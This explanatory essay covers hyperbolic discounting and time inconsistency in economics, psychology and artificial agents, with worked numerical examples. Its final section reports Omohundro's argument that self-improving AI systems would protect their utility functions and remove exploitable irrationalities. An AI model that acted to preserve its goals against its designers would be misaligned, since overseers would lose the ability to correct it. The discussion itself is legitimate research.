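# Hyperbolic discounting and time inconsistency in AI agents and AI risk

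## How discounting can make preferences reverse

People and animals generally act as if a reward is worth less the longer they must wait for it. Economists and psychologists describe this with a discount function, which gives the weight an agent puts on a reward according to its delay. The value of a future reward is its size multiplied by its weight. An agent can use these values to rank rewards that arrive at different times, and so make plans. But as time passes, the delays shrink and the weights change, which can reverse the ranking. The agent then abandons its plan although it has learned nothing new. Economists call this time inconsistency. The idea comes from economics and the study of animal behaviour. It bears on artificial agents because designers give many of them a discount function too, and because anyone who infers a person's values from their choices has to decide which choices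 reflect those values.

Most of the literature uses one of these formulas:

- Exponential discounting gives a reward at delay t the weight γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. Each extra unit of delay cuts value by the same proportion.
- Hyperbolic discounting gives the weight 1/(1+kt), where k measures impatience. The weight falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones.
- Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, or the beta-delta model, gives weight 1 to the present and βδ^t to every later period, with β below 1. In effect β is a flat penalty on everything that isn't immediate.

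### One choice, seen on different days

Suppose an agent can have 16 units of some good on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday, and discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per day. On Monday, the 16 units are one day away and have weight 1/2, so they are worth 8. The 30 units are two days away and have weight 1/3, so they are worth 10, and the agent plans to wait for Wednesday. On Tuesday, the 16 units are available immediately and are worth 16, while the 30 are still a day away and are worth 15, so the agent takes the 16.

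The agent's preference reverses because it discounts the wait from Tuesday to Wednesday more steeply once Tuesday arrives. On Monday, that extra day cuts a reward's value by a third, so the agent prefers a Wednesday reward to 16 on Tuesday if the later reward is above 24. By Tuesday, the same wait cuts the value by half, and the Wednesday reward must be above 32. The agent therefore plans on Monday to wait for a reward of 30, but on Tuesday it takes the 16 instead.

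An exponential discounter charges the same price from wherever it looks. With γ = 0.6 it prefers Wednesday on both days; with γ = 0.5 it prefers Tuesday on both days. Impatience alone therefore doesn't produce reversals. Quasi-hyperbolic weights with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 do produce one, though they get there by a different route, as the values on successive days make plain:

| Discount function | Sunday (16 / 30) | Monday (16 / 30) | Tuesday (16 / 30) |
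|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.6 | 5.76 / 6.48 | 9.6 / 10.8 | 16 / 18 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 5.33 / 7.5 | 8 / 10 | 16 / 15 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 1 | 8 / 15 | 8 / 15 | 16 / 15 |

The preference for Wednesday weakens a little each day under hyperbolic discounting, but under quasi-hyperbolic discounting it stays constant until Tuesday, when it disappears.

### Why only exponential discounting is safe

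Strotz (1955) showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that, if the weight a person gives a future outcome depends only on its delay, they will keep confirming a plan each time they reconsider it only if they discount exponentially.

To prove this, let D(t) be the weight on a reward at delay t, with D(0) = 1, and consider two rewards due in t and t+1 days. The agent prefers the later one if D(t+1)/D(t) is greater than the size of the earlier reward divided by the size of the later one. Tomorrow the delays will be t−1 and t, so the ratio of weights will be D(t)/D(t−1). If the two ratios of weights differ, some pair of rewards has a size ratio between them, as 16/30 is between 1/2 and 2/3, and the agent's preference for that pair reverses. An agent that never reverses must therefore have the same ratio, γ, at every delay. Then D(1) = γ, D(2) = γ², and so on, which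 is exponential discounting. Conversely, if the weights are γ^t, each passing day multiplies them all by 1/γ and leaves every ranking unchanged.

Strotz modeled a consumer who spreads a fixed stock over a lifetime in continuous time, but the reasoning is the same. A consumer who decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 will confirm the decision in 1957 if the relative importance of the two years hasn't changed.

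The condition that weight depends only on delay matters a good deal. Strotz's illustration is a drink of champagne on 26 September. Someone may care about it because the date is close or because it is a birthday, and only the closeness changes as September approaches. Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, presses the point further: a discount function can have exactly the shape of a hyperbola and still be consistent, provided the agent attaches its weights to calendar dates. Let an agent on Monday give Tuesday the weight 1/2 and Wednesday 1/3, and let it keep those proportions all week. On Tuesday it still counts Wednesday at two-thirds of Tuesday, compares 16 with 20, and waits. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, gives the general condition. Plans made on different dates agree exactly when the weight that date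 t gives to date s can be written σ(s)/σ(t) for some function σ. If that weight must also depend on delay alone, only the exponential is left. (An agent whose discount rule changes with its age needs separate treatment.)

### What an agent can do about it

An agent is called naive if it fails to foresee that its preferences will reverse. In the example, a naive agent sincerely plans on Monday to wait, but takes the 16 on Tuesday. Strotz called such a person a spendthrift.

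A sophisticated agent foresees the reversal, and one strategy Strotz described for it is precommitment, which means acting now to restrict or change what one will choose later. On Monday the agent values its plan at 10 and the outcome it expects at 8, so it would give up as much as 2 units that day to have somebody withdraw Tuesday's offer. Strotz saw the same motive in Christmas savings clubs with poor rates of return, and in his own decision to draw a nine-month salary over twelve months. He thought the real puzzle was why people don't bind themselves more often, and his explanation was that they are uncertain about the future and want to keep their options open in case they need the money.

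The alternative is consistent planning, in which the agent rules out every plan it knows it won't carry out and picks the best of the rest. With only the two original offers and no way to bind itself, it ends up with the 16, as the naive agent does, but it expects to. Foresight can change its behaviour when there is another option, such as an offer of 9 on Monday. The naive agent turns down the 9 because it expects to get the 30, which it values at 10. The sophisticated agent knows it would end up with the 16, which it values at 8, so it takes the 9.

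A resolute agent keeps to its original plan. It lets the 16 go by on Tuesday and collects 30 on Wednesday, with no device and no payment. That looks like the best result, but on Tuesday the agent has to pass up something it values at 16 for something it values at 15. Strotz wrote that it is not rational to follow an old plan merely because it was once optimal, if it is no longer the best one. His objection is weaker if the agent has some present reason to keep to its plans, beyond having once made them. George Ainslie tries to supply such a reason in his theory of willpower.

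Real people seem to be partly naive. *Now or Later?*, a lecture on procrastination (Crawford, 2014), describes DellaVigna and Malmendier's study of health clubs. Members paid about $75 a month for about four visits, or about $19 a visit, when they could have paid $10 at the door. Time-inconsistent members who predicted their own behaviour correctly would not have joined.

### Laibson's consumer

Strotz's solution for the consistent planner was flawed, as Tyson recounts, and correcting it changed how economists model the problem. They now usually treat the planner as a series of selves, one for each date, and look for an equilibrium in which each self makes its best choice given what later selves will do.

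David Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) applied this game to household saving. It took the quasi-hyperbolic weights that Phelps and Pollak had used in 1968 to model altruism between generations and applied them within a single life. Laibson's consumer is sophisticated and can hold wealth either as money she can spend at once or as an asset she must decide to sell one period before she receives the proceeds. That delay lets today's self keep wealth out of the reach of tomorrow's self, as a pension or a house does. Laibson calculated that over two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994 was illiquid in this sense.

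Easy credit can therefore do harm. If the consumer can borrow instantly against the illiquid asset, she can no longer use it to bind her later selves. Laibson found that with β = 0.6, she would need a one-off payment equal to 9% of current output to move willingly to an economy with instant credit. In the standard model, where β = 1, extra options never hurt her, so the loss is zero.

The asset figures fit the theory but do little to confirm it. People buy houses to live in, and Laibson grants that illiquid assets have other attractions. Tyson adds that tax-favoured pensions may be better understood as incentives that governments and employers design to steer savers than as devices savers seek out to control themselves.

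The beta-delta form became popular largely because it is easy to work with. It discounts exponentially between future dates, and the conflict comes entirely from β, which gives extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, known as present bias. Crawford uses β = 1/2 and δ = 1 to explain why people put off exercise that costs 6 on the day and brings 8 later. Seen from today, exercising today is worth −6 + 4 = −2, while exercising tomorrow is worth −3 + 4 = 1. The agent therefore plans to exercise tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes, exercising that day is again worth −2.

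In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, Ainslie (2012) objects that this simplification misses reversals between two rewards that both lie in the future. Some subjects chose $50 after one year over $100 after three, but often stopped favouring the $50 when both payments were moved three years later. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting can't produce this reversal because β applies equally to all four payments and cancels out. A hyperbola produces it whenever k is above 1 per year.

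### Is the curve a mistake?

In a well-known 1981 study, Richard Thaler asked people what later sum they would value as much as $15 immediately. Crawford reports typical answers of $20 for a wait of one month and $100 for a wait of ten years. These imply discount rates of 345% a year over the month and about 19% a year over the decade. A constant rate can't fit both answers, because someone who applied the one-month rate for ten years would ask for more than $14 quadrillion. A single hyperbola doesn't fit both either, since the one-month answer implies a k of 4 per year and the ten-year answer a k of about 0.57. The questions were hypothetical, though Crawford says real choices give similar results.

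Answers like these establish that discount rates fall with delay. But respondents compare the different delays at a single point in time, so the answers don't show anyone abandoning a plan. The curve therefore doesn't prove inconsistency, as can be shown mathematically.

Suppose an agent discounts only because a promised reward may vanish before it arrives. If the chance of loss per unit of time is a constant λ, the hazard rate, then the reward survives to time t with probability e^(−λt), and the agent discounts exponentially. Now suppose the agent doesn't know λ. It should then average over the possible values. Peter Sozou worked out in 1998 what follows, and *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out the condition under which the average is exactly hyperbolic. Let the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k,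 whose density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). Then

∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt),

with the integral running from zero to infinity. High hazards dominate the average at short delays. At long delays the cases in which the reward survives at all are mostly those in which the hazard was low, so each further day of waiting costs less.

With k = 1 per day, this agent values the two rewards on Monday at 8 and 10, exactly as before. Suppose one hazard threatens both rewards together. If they are still on offer on Tuesday, that is evidence that λ is low, and by Bayes's rule the agent's estimate of the mean hazard drops from 1 to 1/2. Wednesday's weight is now 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3, so the agent compares 16 with 20 and waits. Its weights have the form σ(s)/σ(t) that Tyson's condition requires, and it never departs from its plan. Its preference would reverse only if it still held Monday's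 beliefs on Tuesday.

Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), also argue in general terms that Sozou's model cannot explain why people change their minds as a date approaches. They think survival should make the agent more determined to wait, and it does if each reward faces a separate risk at the same unknown rate. The survival of both is then stronger evidence that the rate is low, so Wednesday's weight rises to 3/4 and the 30 is worth 22.5. They conclude that the literature uses "hyperbolic discounting" in two senses. One is that people are more patient about pairs of rewards that are further off. The other is that a person's choice within one pair changes over time, and only this can amount to time inconsistency.

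Even a change of mind may be sensible. In Dasgupta and Maskin's own model, the uncertainty is about when a reward will come. A blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a richer blackberry bush that will probably ripen later, though either may ripen early. It starts with the blackberries, partly for the chance of an early feast. As time passes without one, that chance shrinks, which lowers the value of waiting more for the richer fruit, so at some point the bird does better to switch. Its reversal is not inconsistent, because it has learned something in the meantime. But an animal with urges suited to that world can go wrong when rewards follow an unusual timetable and the same switch no longer benefits it.

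*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) models agents that care equally about all dates but see future rewards through noise, whose variance grows in proportion to the delay. A Bayesian agent adjusts a noisy signal towards the value it expected beforehand. If that value is zero, its average estimate of a reward at delay t is the true value times 1/(1+αt), where α is the variance of the noise over one period divided by the variance of rewards in general. If α is 1 per day and the agent must choose between a reward worth 16 on Tuesday and one worth 30 on Wednesday, its average estimates on Monday are 8 and 10, which favour the later reward. On Tuesday they are 16 and 15, which favour the earlier one, though the true values to the agent have not changed.

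This agent's preferences reverse, but it has no wish to bind itself, because it expects to judge better on Tuesday than on Monday. Foreseeing Wednesday more clearly would help it. Gabaix and Laibson cite monkeys that discounted at about 10% per second in an abstract computer task but hardly at all when the same delays appeared as a foraging problem, a difference that is hard to explain by a fixed taste for the present. They also note that people in experiments will pay little or nothing for commitment, though this isn't decisive, because naive hyperbolic discounters wouldn't pay either. Noise in foresight also doesn't explain why some animals choose to bind themselves, as in experiments Ainslie reports, where they pecked a key to avoid a later choice between immediate and delayed food.

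*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, November 2026) is the most recent attempt to combine these explanations. It reduces choices in economics, ecology and machine learning to one rule, which is to wait as long as the reward is growing faster than the discount rate. Its version of the hazard argument gives a family of curves, (1 + mt/n)^(−n), where m is the average hazard and n measures how tightly the possible hazards cluster around it. The curve is the ordinary hyperbola when n = 1 and approaches an exponential as n goes to infinity. The paper also shows that an outside observer cannot distinguish slowing growth in a reward from steeper discounting by the agent. A measured discount rate may therefore reflect what people expect from a reward as much as their patience.

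Tannira and Bettencourt conclude that hyperbolic discounting can be a rational response to circumstances, and they are right not to claim more. Risk of death, the most obvious hazard, predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than the rates researchers observe. Other risks and costs of waiting would therefore have to explain nearly all of the effect, and nobody has yet measured them separately from the rewards. The paper also leaves out quasi-hyperbolic present bias, the sudden drop in the weight given to rewards between now and the next moment.

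## Ainslie's theory of bargaining and self-binding among successive selves

In George Ainslie's theory of willpower, an agent has a present reason to keep to its plan because giving in today makes it less likely to hold out next time. Ainslie, a psychiatrist who designed some of the first experiments on hyperbolic discounting, set out the theory in *Picoeconomics* (1992) and *Breakdown of Will* (2001). "Picoeconomics" is his name for economics on a scale smaller than the person.

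The theory assumes that reward selects behaviour. Options compete on their expected reward, discounted for delay, and the one with the highest value wins, with no separate faculty of reason to overrule the result. Ainslie uses the word "interest" for the set of behaviours that a particular reward has selected, so a drinker has one interest in drinking and another in being fit for work. If the drinker discounted exponentially, the same interest would prevail however near or far the rewards were. With hyperbolic discounting, drinking can win for a few hours each day, which provides enough reward to maintain the habit. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives the example of the writer John Cheever. Someone like him plans in the morning to be productive in the evening, but in the afternoon he prefers to drink. To get his evening's work done, he has to do something in the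 morning to counter that afternoon preference.

Pigeons can learn to bind their future choices. In *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control* (1972), Rachlin and Green offered pigeons two seconds of access to grain immediately or four seconds of access after a four-second wait. The birds always took the smaller reward. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice between two keys, one leading after a delay to the same pair of options and the other leading after the same delay to only the larger reward. The birds chose the first key when the delay was short, and then took the smaller reward, but they chose the second key when the delay was long.

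Ainslie's own experiment, *Impulse Control in Pigeons* (1974), isolated self-binding more cleanly. A pigeon got a small, immediate reward for pecking a key and a larger, later one for leaving it alone. Most birds pecked on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then gave them a key of another colour earlier in the trial, whose only effect was to stop the tempting key from becoming available. Three of the ten birds consistently pecked it, and they did not peck it when it lacked this effect. Three birds is a small number, but their behaviour cannot be explained by their having been taught to value self-control. Ainslie also cites animals that pressed a lever to commit themselves to a small, early shock when they would otherwise have put it off and received a worse one.

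### Choosing for a whole series

People often have no such key to press. Ainslie's central claim is that they can manage without one by bundling, or choosing for a whole series of similar occasions at once.

Suppose the offer of 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday is repeated a week later. On the first Tuesday, with k = 1 per day, the sooner reward is worth 16 and the later one 15, so an agent choosing for that week alone takes the sooner reward. If the agent instead makes one choice for both weeks, it also counts next week's 16, which is seven days away and worth 16/8 = 2, and next week's 30, which is eight days away and worth 30/9 = 3.33. The two sooner rewards total 18 and the two later ones 18.33, so the agent waits. The combined choice favors waiting because only the first sooner reward is immediate, and in every later pair the larger reward is worth more.

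Bundling doesn't change an exponential discounter's preference. The two sooner rewards are worth 16(1 + γ⁷) and the two later ones 30γ(1 + γ⁷). The second week multiplies both values by the same factor, so their order stays the same. With γ = 0.5, the totals are 16.125 and 15.117, in the same proportion as 16 and 15. Quasi-hyperbolic discounters do respond to bundling. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the totals are 24 for taking the sooner rewards and 30 for waiting. A bundling effect is therefore evidence against exponential discounting, but it doesn't by itself show that the discount curve is a hyperbola.

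Kirby and Guastello tested the effect in 2001 by giving students five weekly choices between a smaller sum immediately and a larger one a week later. Students who had to choose for all five weeks at once, as a bundle, picked the larger sums more often than students who chose each week. The difference was greater when the reward was pizza instead of money. In 2003 Ainslie and John Monterosso found that rats also waited more often when one choice settled three trials. In *Willpower with and without effort* (2021), Ainslie concedes that the human results, from short series and small rewards, "have not been dramatic". The experiments show that bundling increases patience, but because the researchers imposed the bundles, the results don't show whether people bundle their own choices and stick to them.

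### Why a bundle needs enforcing

However, the agent has a better option than waiting both times. It can take the 16 today and wait next week, which is worth 16 + 3.33 = 19.33. The table gives the value of each combination to the agent on the first Tuesday.

| | Next week it waits | Next week it takes the 16 |
|---|---|---|
| **This week it waits** | 18.33 | 17 |
| **This week it takes the 16** | 19.33 | 18 |

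These numbers have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. The agent gains 1 unit by taking the 16 today, whatever happens next week, so waiting makes sense only if it changes what the agent will do then.

Ainslie argues that it does, because people don't know for certain how they will behave and use their own conduct as evidence. Someone who breaks a diet today expects less of the diet tomorrow, so they then have less to lose by breaking it again and are more likely to do so. In the example, waiting next week rather than taking the 16 is worth 1.33 to today's agent. It should therefore wait today if doing so raises the chance of waiting next week by more than 75 percentage points. That is a large effect for one choice to have, but if the choice affects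 four further weeks, the required rise falls to about 32 points in each.

The mechanism also requires that the agent not know when the series will end. In the last week of a known series, the agent has no later choice to protect, so it takes the 16 instead of waiting. If it clearly foresees this, it has no reason to wait the week before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. Ainslie's mechanism therefore suits an agent that is unsure what it will do in the future and doesn't foresee a final choice.

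Maglio and Hershfield, commenting on the 2021 article, objected that bargaining among successive selves can't be a true repeated prisoner's dilemma, because a future self cannot punish a past one. Ainslie agrees but thinks the incentives work the same way. He illustrates them with a game in which people in a room take turns choosing between a dollar for themselves and ten cents for everyone present. Cooperating costs a player 90 cents, so it pays only if it leads more than nine later players to cooperate too. Nobody retaliates, but each player looks at the earlier choices to judge what later players will do.

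Ainslie's best-known argument for the theory is a thought experiment devised by Monterosso. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette, and an angel tells her that from tomorrow she will smoke a pack a day whatever she does now. She seems to have no reason to refuse the cigarette. She also seems to have no reason to refuse it if the angel says instead that she will never smoke again after today. Refusing appears worth the effort only while her future smoking is in doubt, so the cigarette must matter as a precedent.

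Real lapses also provide some evidence. When people who have been resisting alcohol, food or cigarettes give in once, their confidence that they can resist again drops sharply. In one experiment with alcoholics, craving followed the belief that they had drunk alcohol rather than the alcohol itself. These findings fit the theory, though a strong craving could cause both the lapse and the loss of confidence. A more direct laboratory test gave the theory little support. Two hundred adults did long, boring tasks a week apart and predicted beforehand how much they would do. They showed little awareness that the first session would teach them anything about the second. Ainslie answers that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably didn't regard their stated intentions as resolutions. He may be right, but the key step in the theory then rests mostly on introspection. He had admitted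 in *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining*, a chapter of *Breakdown of Will*, that the hypothesis goes beyond documented fact.

### Bright lines and compulsion

Since the best option at any moment is to make one exception and behave well afterwards, the agent will look for reasons why today doesn't count. A personal rule therefore works better if it has a bright line, a boundary that is hard to cross without noticing. "No cigarettes" has a bright line, unlike "not too many cigarettes". An exception can be safe if it stands out and doesn't easily lead to others, such as a cigarette on one's birthday. For a recovering alcoholic, even an exception of this kind may be too risky, and Alcoholics Anonymous treats any drink as a lapse.

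The same mechanism can make people rigid. Suppose that for one week only, the Tuesday offer rises from 16 to 21. On Monday the agent values the 21 at 10.5 and Wednesday's 30 at 10, so it prefers the sooner reward even a day ahead. On Tuesday the 21 is ahead by 6. But the agent has a rule of always waiting, and it believes that a single exception would destroy the rule for the next half-year. Those 26 weeks of waiting are worth about 6.6 to it, so it turns down an offer it would otherwise have preferred on both days. If its fear of setting a precedent is exaggerated, refusing leaves it worse off by both its Monday and its Tuesday valuations.

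Failures set precedents as well. Ainslie describes a student who tries to speak in class and loses her nerve. If she tries again and fails, she may lose confidence in her courage elsewhere, so she has a reason to decide that she can't talk in class. The decision protects the rest of her resolve but makes this weakness permanent. He compares this build-up of precedents to the way old bureaucracies become rigid.

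### What the commentators disputed

Twenty-six commentators responded to the 2021 article. In his *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort* (2021), Ainslie found no apparent disagreement among them that people discount hyperbolically, although some thought other models would give the same predictions.

The economist and philosopher Don Ross argues in *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?* (2021) that Ainslie gives discounting too much weight. Animals in the wild seldom face choices that differ only in timing, and much of what people have to learn is how to deal with uncertainty. Ainslie replies that animals show hyperbolic curves in repeated trials with delays of a few seconds, and that Ross had co-authored an experiment that separated risk from delay. But that experiment also poses a problem for Ainslie, because exponential curves fitted about half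 of the adult subjects better than hyperbolic ones. He suggests that these adults discounted hyperbolically as children and have since learned to compensate. This may be true, but if exponential choices count as self-control and hyperbolic ones as a lack of it, no set of adult choices can refute the theory. A proper test would have to follow the same people as they grow up, or stop them from bundling their choices.

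Several commentators attribute temptation to a separate "hot" system in the brain that appetite or emotion switches on. Ainslie accepts that arousal makes people less patient, but he points out that it doesn't last long enough to explain why people put off dull chores or spend weeks buying a house against their better judgement.

Ainslie and his critics also disagree about whether resolve takes effort. Ainslie distinguishes resolve, in which someone treats a choice as a test case, from suppression, in which they keep their attention off the temptation. He thinks only suppression is inherently effortful. Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, reply that his effortless cases are habits left behind by earlier resolve. Inzlicht and Friese go further in *Willpower is overrated*, citing some studies of daily life in which people who tried to resist a temptation succeeded less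 than half the time. They think conscientious people do well because they build good routines. Ainslie calls such routines the product of successful resolve, and says a few unexcused lapses can destroy a good habit but not a mere routine. So he and Massin and Gauchot disagree mainly about what to call the finished habit. He and Inzlicht and Friese disagree about how people acquire one, which figures on momentary resistance can't settle.

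### Binding from outside, and resolute choice

Other theorists put more weight on external devices. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote that smokers behave as if they had two selves, one that wants clean lungs and another that adores tobacco, and he studied the tactics one self could use against the other. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) took its model from Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Everyday examples include paying more to buy tempting food in small packets and asking for early deadlines on term papers. These devices work even if the person no longer finds their own resolutions credible, whereas Ainslie's mechanism does not.

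Elster had also treated constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he came to doubt the comparison with individuals. The people who write a constitution are often trying to bind others, such as their opponents or the next generation, and a society has no outside party to hold it to its commitments. The first doubt also applies to individuals to some extent, since an earlier self binds a later self that disagrees with it.

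External binding usually requires giving something up, and Edward McClennen based his argument for resolute choice on that loss. Suppose the agent gives up 1 unit of Wednesday's reward to have Tuesday's offer withdrawn, leaving it with 29. On both Monday and Tuesday, it would prefer the full 30, which it would get if it could carry out its plan without external binding. McClennen concludes that a rational agent can coordinate with itself in this way.

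Strotz's objection still applies, because on Tuesday the agent is comparing 16 with 15, not 30 with 29. In a related debate about agents with incomplete preferences, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues similarly that options no longer available shouldn't affect a choice. Some defenders of resolute choice say an agent should keep to a plan that was reasonable to adopt unless it learns something it did not anticipate. This rule would require the agent to wait, because it knew on Monday how it would feel on Tuesday, but Gustafsson's objection calls the rule into question. Ainslie avoids the problem because his agent would risk its prospects in later weeks by not waiting on Tuesday. But his theory gives the agent no reason to wait if the choice will never recur and nothing else depends on it.

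### Warring selves on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

These ideas reached writers on artificial intelligence partly through the blog Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, the rationality forum that grew out of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who founded LessWrong, published *Against Discount Rates* on 21 January 2008. According to the summary reposted by MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Against Discount Rates*, its main thesis is that we shouldn't care less about the future than about the present. Yudkowsky added that any discount curve other than the exponential forces people to wage war against their future selves. For example, someone with such a curve would pay a dollar in 2008 to get option A in 2011 instead of option B in 2010, then pay another dollar in 2009 to switch back.

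A commenter later replied that this overstates the problem. Selves with different goals are no more bound to fight than two people with different goals, and they can use bargains or commitments that a third party enforces. In the example, the person in 2008 can foresee that the 2009 self will move last and undo the switch, so paying the first dollar is pointless. This is correct for a sophisticated agent, but a naive one would pay both times. Cooperation is still harder to arrange than between two people, because a later self can seldom give an earlier one anything in return. Robin Hanson, the economist who ran Overcoming Bias, suggested a trade of this kind between generations, in which people today invest for the future and their descendants agree to remember and revere them.

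*Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics* introduced Ainslie's theory to LessWrong in 2009. Akrasia is an old philosophical term for weakness of will. The post compares a foreseeable preference reversal to knowing that someone will force you to take a pill that makes you want to murder people. Knowing this, you would act now to limit the damage. One reader objected that akrasia means acting against your better judgement, and that a person might wholeheartedly endorse a bias towards the near term. The objection matters because a hyperbolic curve shows that two selves disagree, but not which one is right.

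The most popular post to build on Ainslie's theory was Scott Alexander's "Schelling fences on slippery slopes" (2012). A Schelling point is a solution that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. Alexander imagines playing a computer game late at night and planning to stop at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes of play are worth more to him than ten minutes of sleep, so he decides to stop at 12:10, when the same reasoning applies again. If he has chosen midnight in advance as his fence, he can see the choice as one between stopping then and probably playing all night. He can't easily put another fence at 12:10, because nothing makes that time more credible than 12:20. The fence is what Ainslie calls a bright line, and Alexander adds an explanation of why some lines hold better than others.

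### Decision theories that replace precommitment

Writers on LessWrong also developed decision theories meant to make many forms of precommitment unnecessary. In a standard example, a traveller is stranded in the desert, and a driver who is very good at reading people will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him once they arrive. Once in town, she is already safe, so she won't pay if she considers only the effects of her present act. The driver foresees this and leaves her behind. An agent that reasons this way would therefore want to bind itself in advance to pay.

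Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses the policy for responding to possible observations that looks best before it makes any of them. That policy includes paying in town, so the agent pays without needing a contract. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach the same result in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) by treating a choice as the output of a decision procedure. The driver's prediction depends on the same procedure, so the driver picks up an agent that would decide to pay.

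Functional decision theory can also partly replace Ainslie's precedents. If the agent will face the same choice next Tuesday and reason about it in the same way, its procedure will give the same answer both times. It can rule out making an exception now and waiting next week (worth 19.33), since next week's self would find an exception just as attractive, and compare waiting both times (18.33) with waiting neither time (18). The agent then waits without having to worry about its reputation with itself. But this requires the occasions to be alike in the relevant respects, and the last occasion in a series with a known end differs from the earlier ones.

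The traveller in the desert example wants the same things throughout, and only her situation changes. The hyperbolic discounter's values change, so that it prefers the 30 on Monday and the 16 on Tuesday. A decision theory is a method for pursuing a given set of values, so we must also specify which day's weights the agent uses. If it scores its policies with Tuesday's weights on Tuesday, and the choice is a single one, it takes the 16 even if it is updateless about its observations. If it keeps using Monday's weights, it waits, but its weights are then tied to calendar dates, as in Rasmusen's example, and it needs no special decision theory. A compromise between the two days would need a rule for dividing the gains between agents with different values, which updateless decision theory does not supply. The commenter who answered Yudkowsky thought that updateless reasoning might give the earlier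 self some bargaining power, but did not work out how much.

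## Time inconsistency in artificial agents

The designer of an artificial agent can choose its discount function, and can even choose one that changes as the agent ages. Strotz's theorem doesn't cover that case, because it assumes that the weight on a reward depends only on its delay. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove a more general result. They let the agent use a new list of weights at every time step, and they allow any environment, including one that responds to its actions partly at random. Write d(k, t) for the weight the agent gives at step k to a reward at step t. The agent keeps to its plans in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a number α(k) such that

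d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

In other words, each later list must be a rescaled copy of the first. As with Strotz's theorem, this is because rescaling leaves every ranking unchanged, and any other change reverses the ranking of some pair of rewards. When the weight on the present is always 1, this is the condition Tyson gives for economic planners.

The theorem allows consistent agents that do not discount exponentially. An agent that counts every reward up to step 1,000 equally and ignores all later rewards will never change its plan. But an agent that always looks exactly 1,000 steps ahead may change its plan, because each step brings new rewards within its horizon.

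### Postponing a reward forever

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which a moving window leaves an agent with no reward. The agent counts only the current step and the next one, both at full weight. At each step it can collect a reward and end the game, or wait. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At the first step the agent prefers 2/3 next time to 1/2 now, so it waits, intending to collect at the second step. At the second step it prefers 3/4 next time, so it waits again. The same thing happens at every later step, so it never collects. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 collects 3/4 at the third step, as it planned from the start.

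A hyperbolic discounter would escape this trap, although the example is sometimes taken as a warning about inconsistency in general. Waiting from step n can multiply the reward by at most 1 + 1/n, while even one step of delay divides its present value by 1 + k, so the agent collects by the time n exceeds 1/k. With k = 1, it collects at once. Other situations can trap agents with present bias. For example, Crawford's exerciser, who always plans to start tomorrow, will never start if she is naive.

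The harm from inconsistency depends on its size. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent's loss, judged by its first list of weights, is at most the sum of the differences between successive lists, plus a small allowance for the distant future. Rounding errors in an exponential discount function therefore do little damage. For the two-step agent, successive lists differ by a full unit at every step, so the bound doesn't rule out large losses. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have the same kind of window, but Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble because few games reward endless delay.

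A sophisticated version of the two-step agent does better. Like Laibson's consumer, it looks for an equilibrium among its successive selves, and Lattimore and Hutter prove that one always exists under their assumptions. Here there are two equilibria, collecting at odd steps and collecting at even steps. The first self prefers the even-step policy, which yields 2/3. If it waits, the second self will collect, because the third self would wait and the fourth step is too far off for the second self to care about. But the selves have to agree on which policy to follow, and the theory doesn't specify how. Lattimore and Hutter count this as another reason to build consistent agents.

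### Would a capable agent repair itself?

An agent that could rewrite its own program might not need its designers to get this right. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gives two reasons to expect such an agent to repair itself. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions, the rules by which they rank outcomes. A chess-playing system that came to value something else would play worse chess, which is bad by its present standards. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) adds that such a system has an incentive to remove any irrationality that others could exploit, if doing so doesn't take too many resources. He allows some exceptions to goal preservation. For instance, a system might deter attacks by adding a preference for retaliation to its utility function and letting others see it.

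It isn't obvious what it means for a hyperbolic discounter to protect its utility function. If its program weights each reward by 1/(1 + delay from now), some of the agent's rankings will change over time even if the program doesn't. To preserve today's rankings, the agent has to alter the program.

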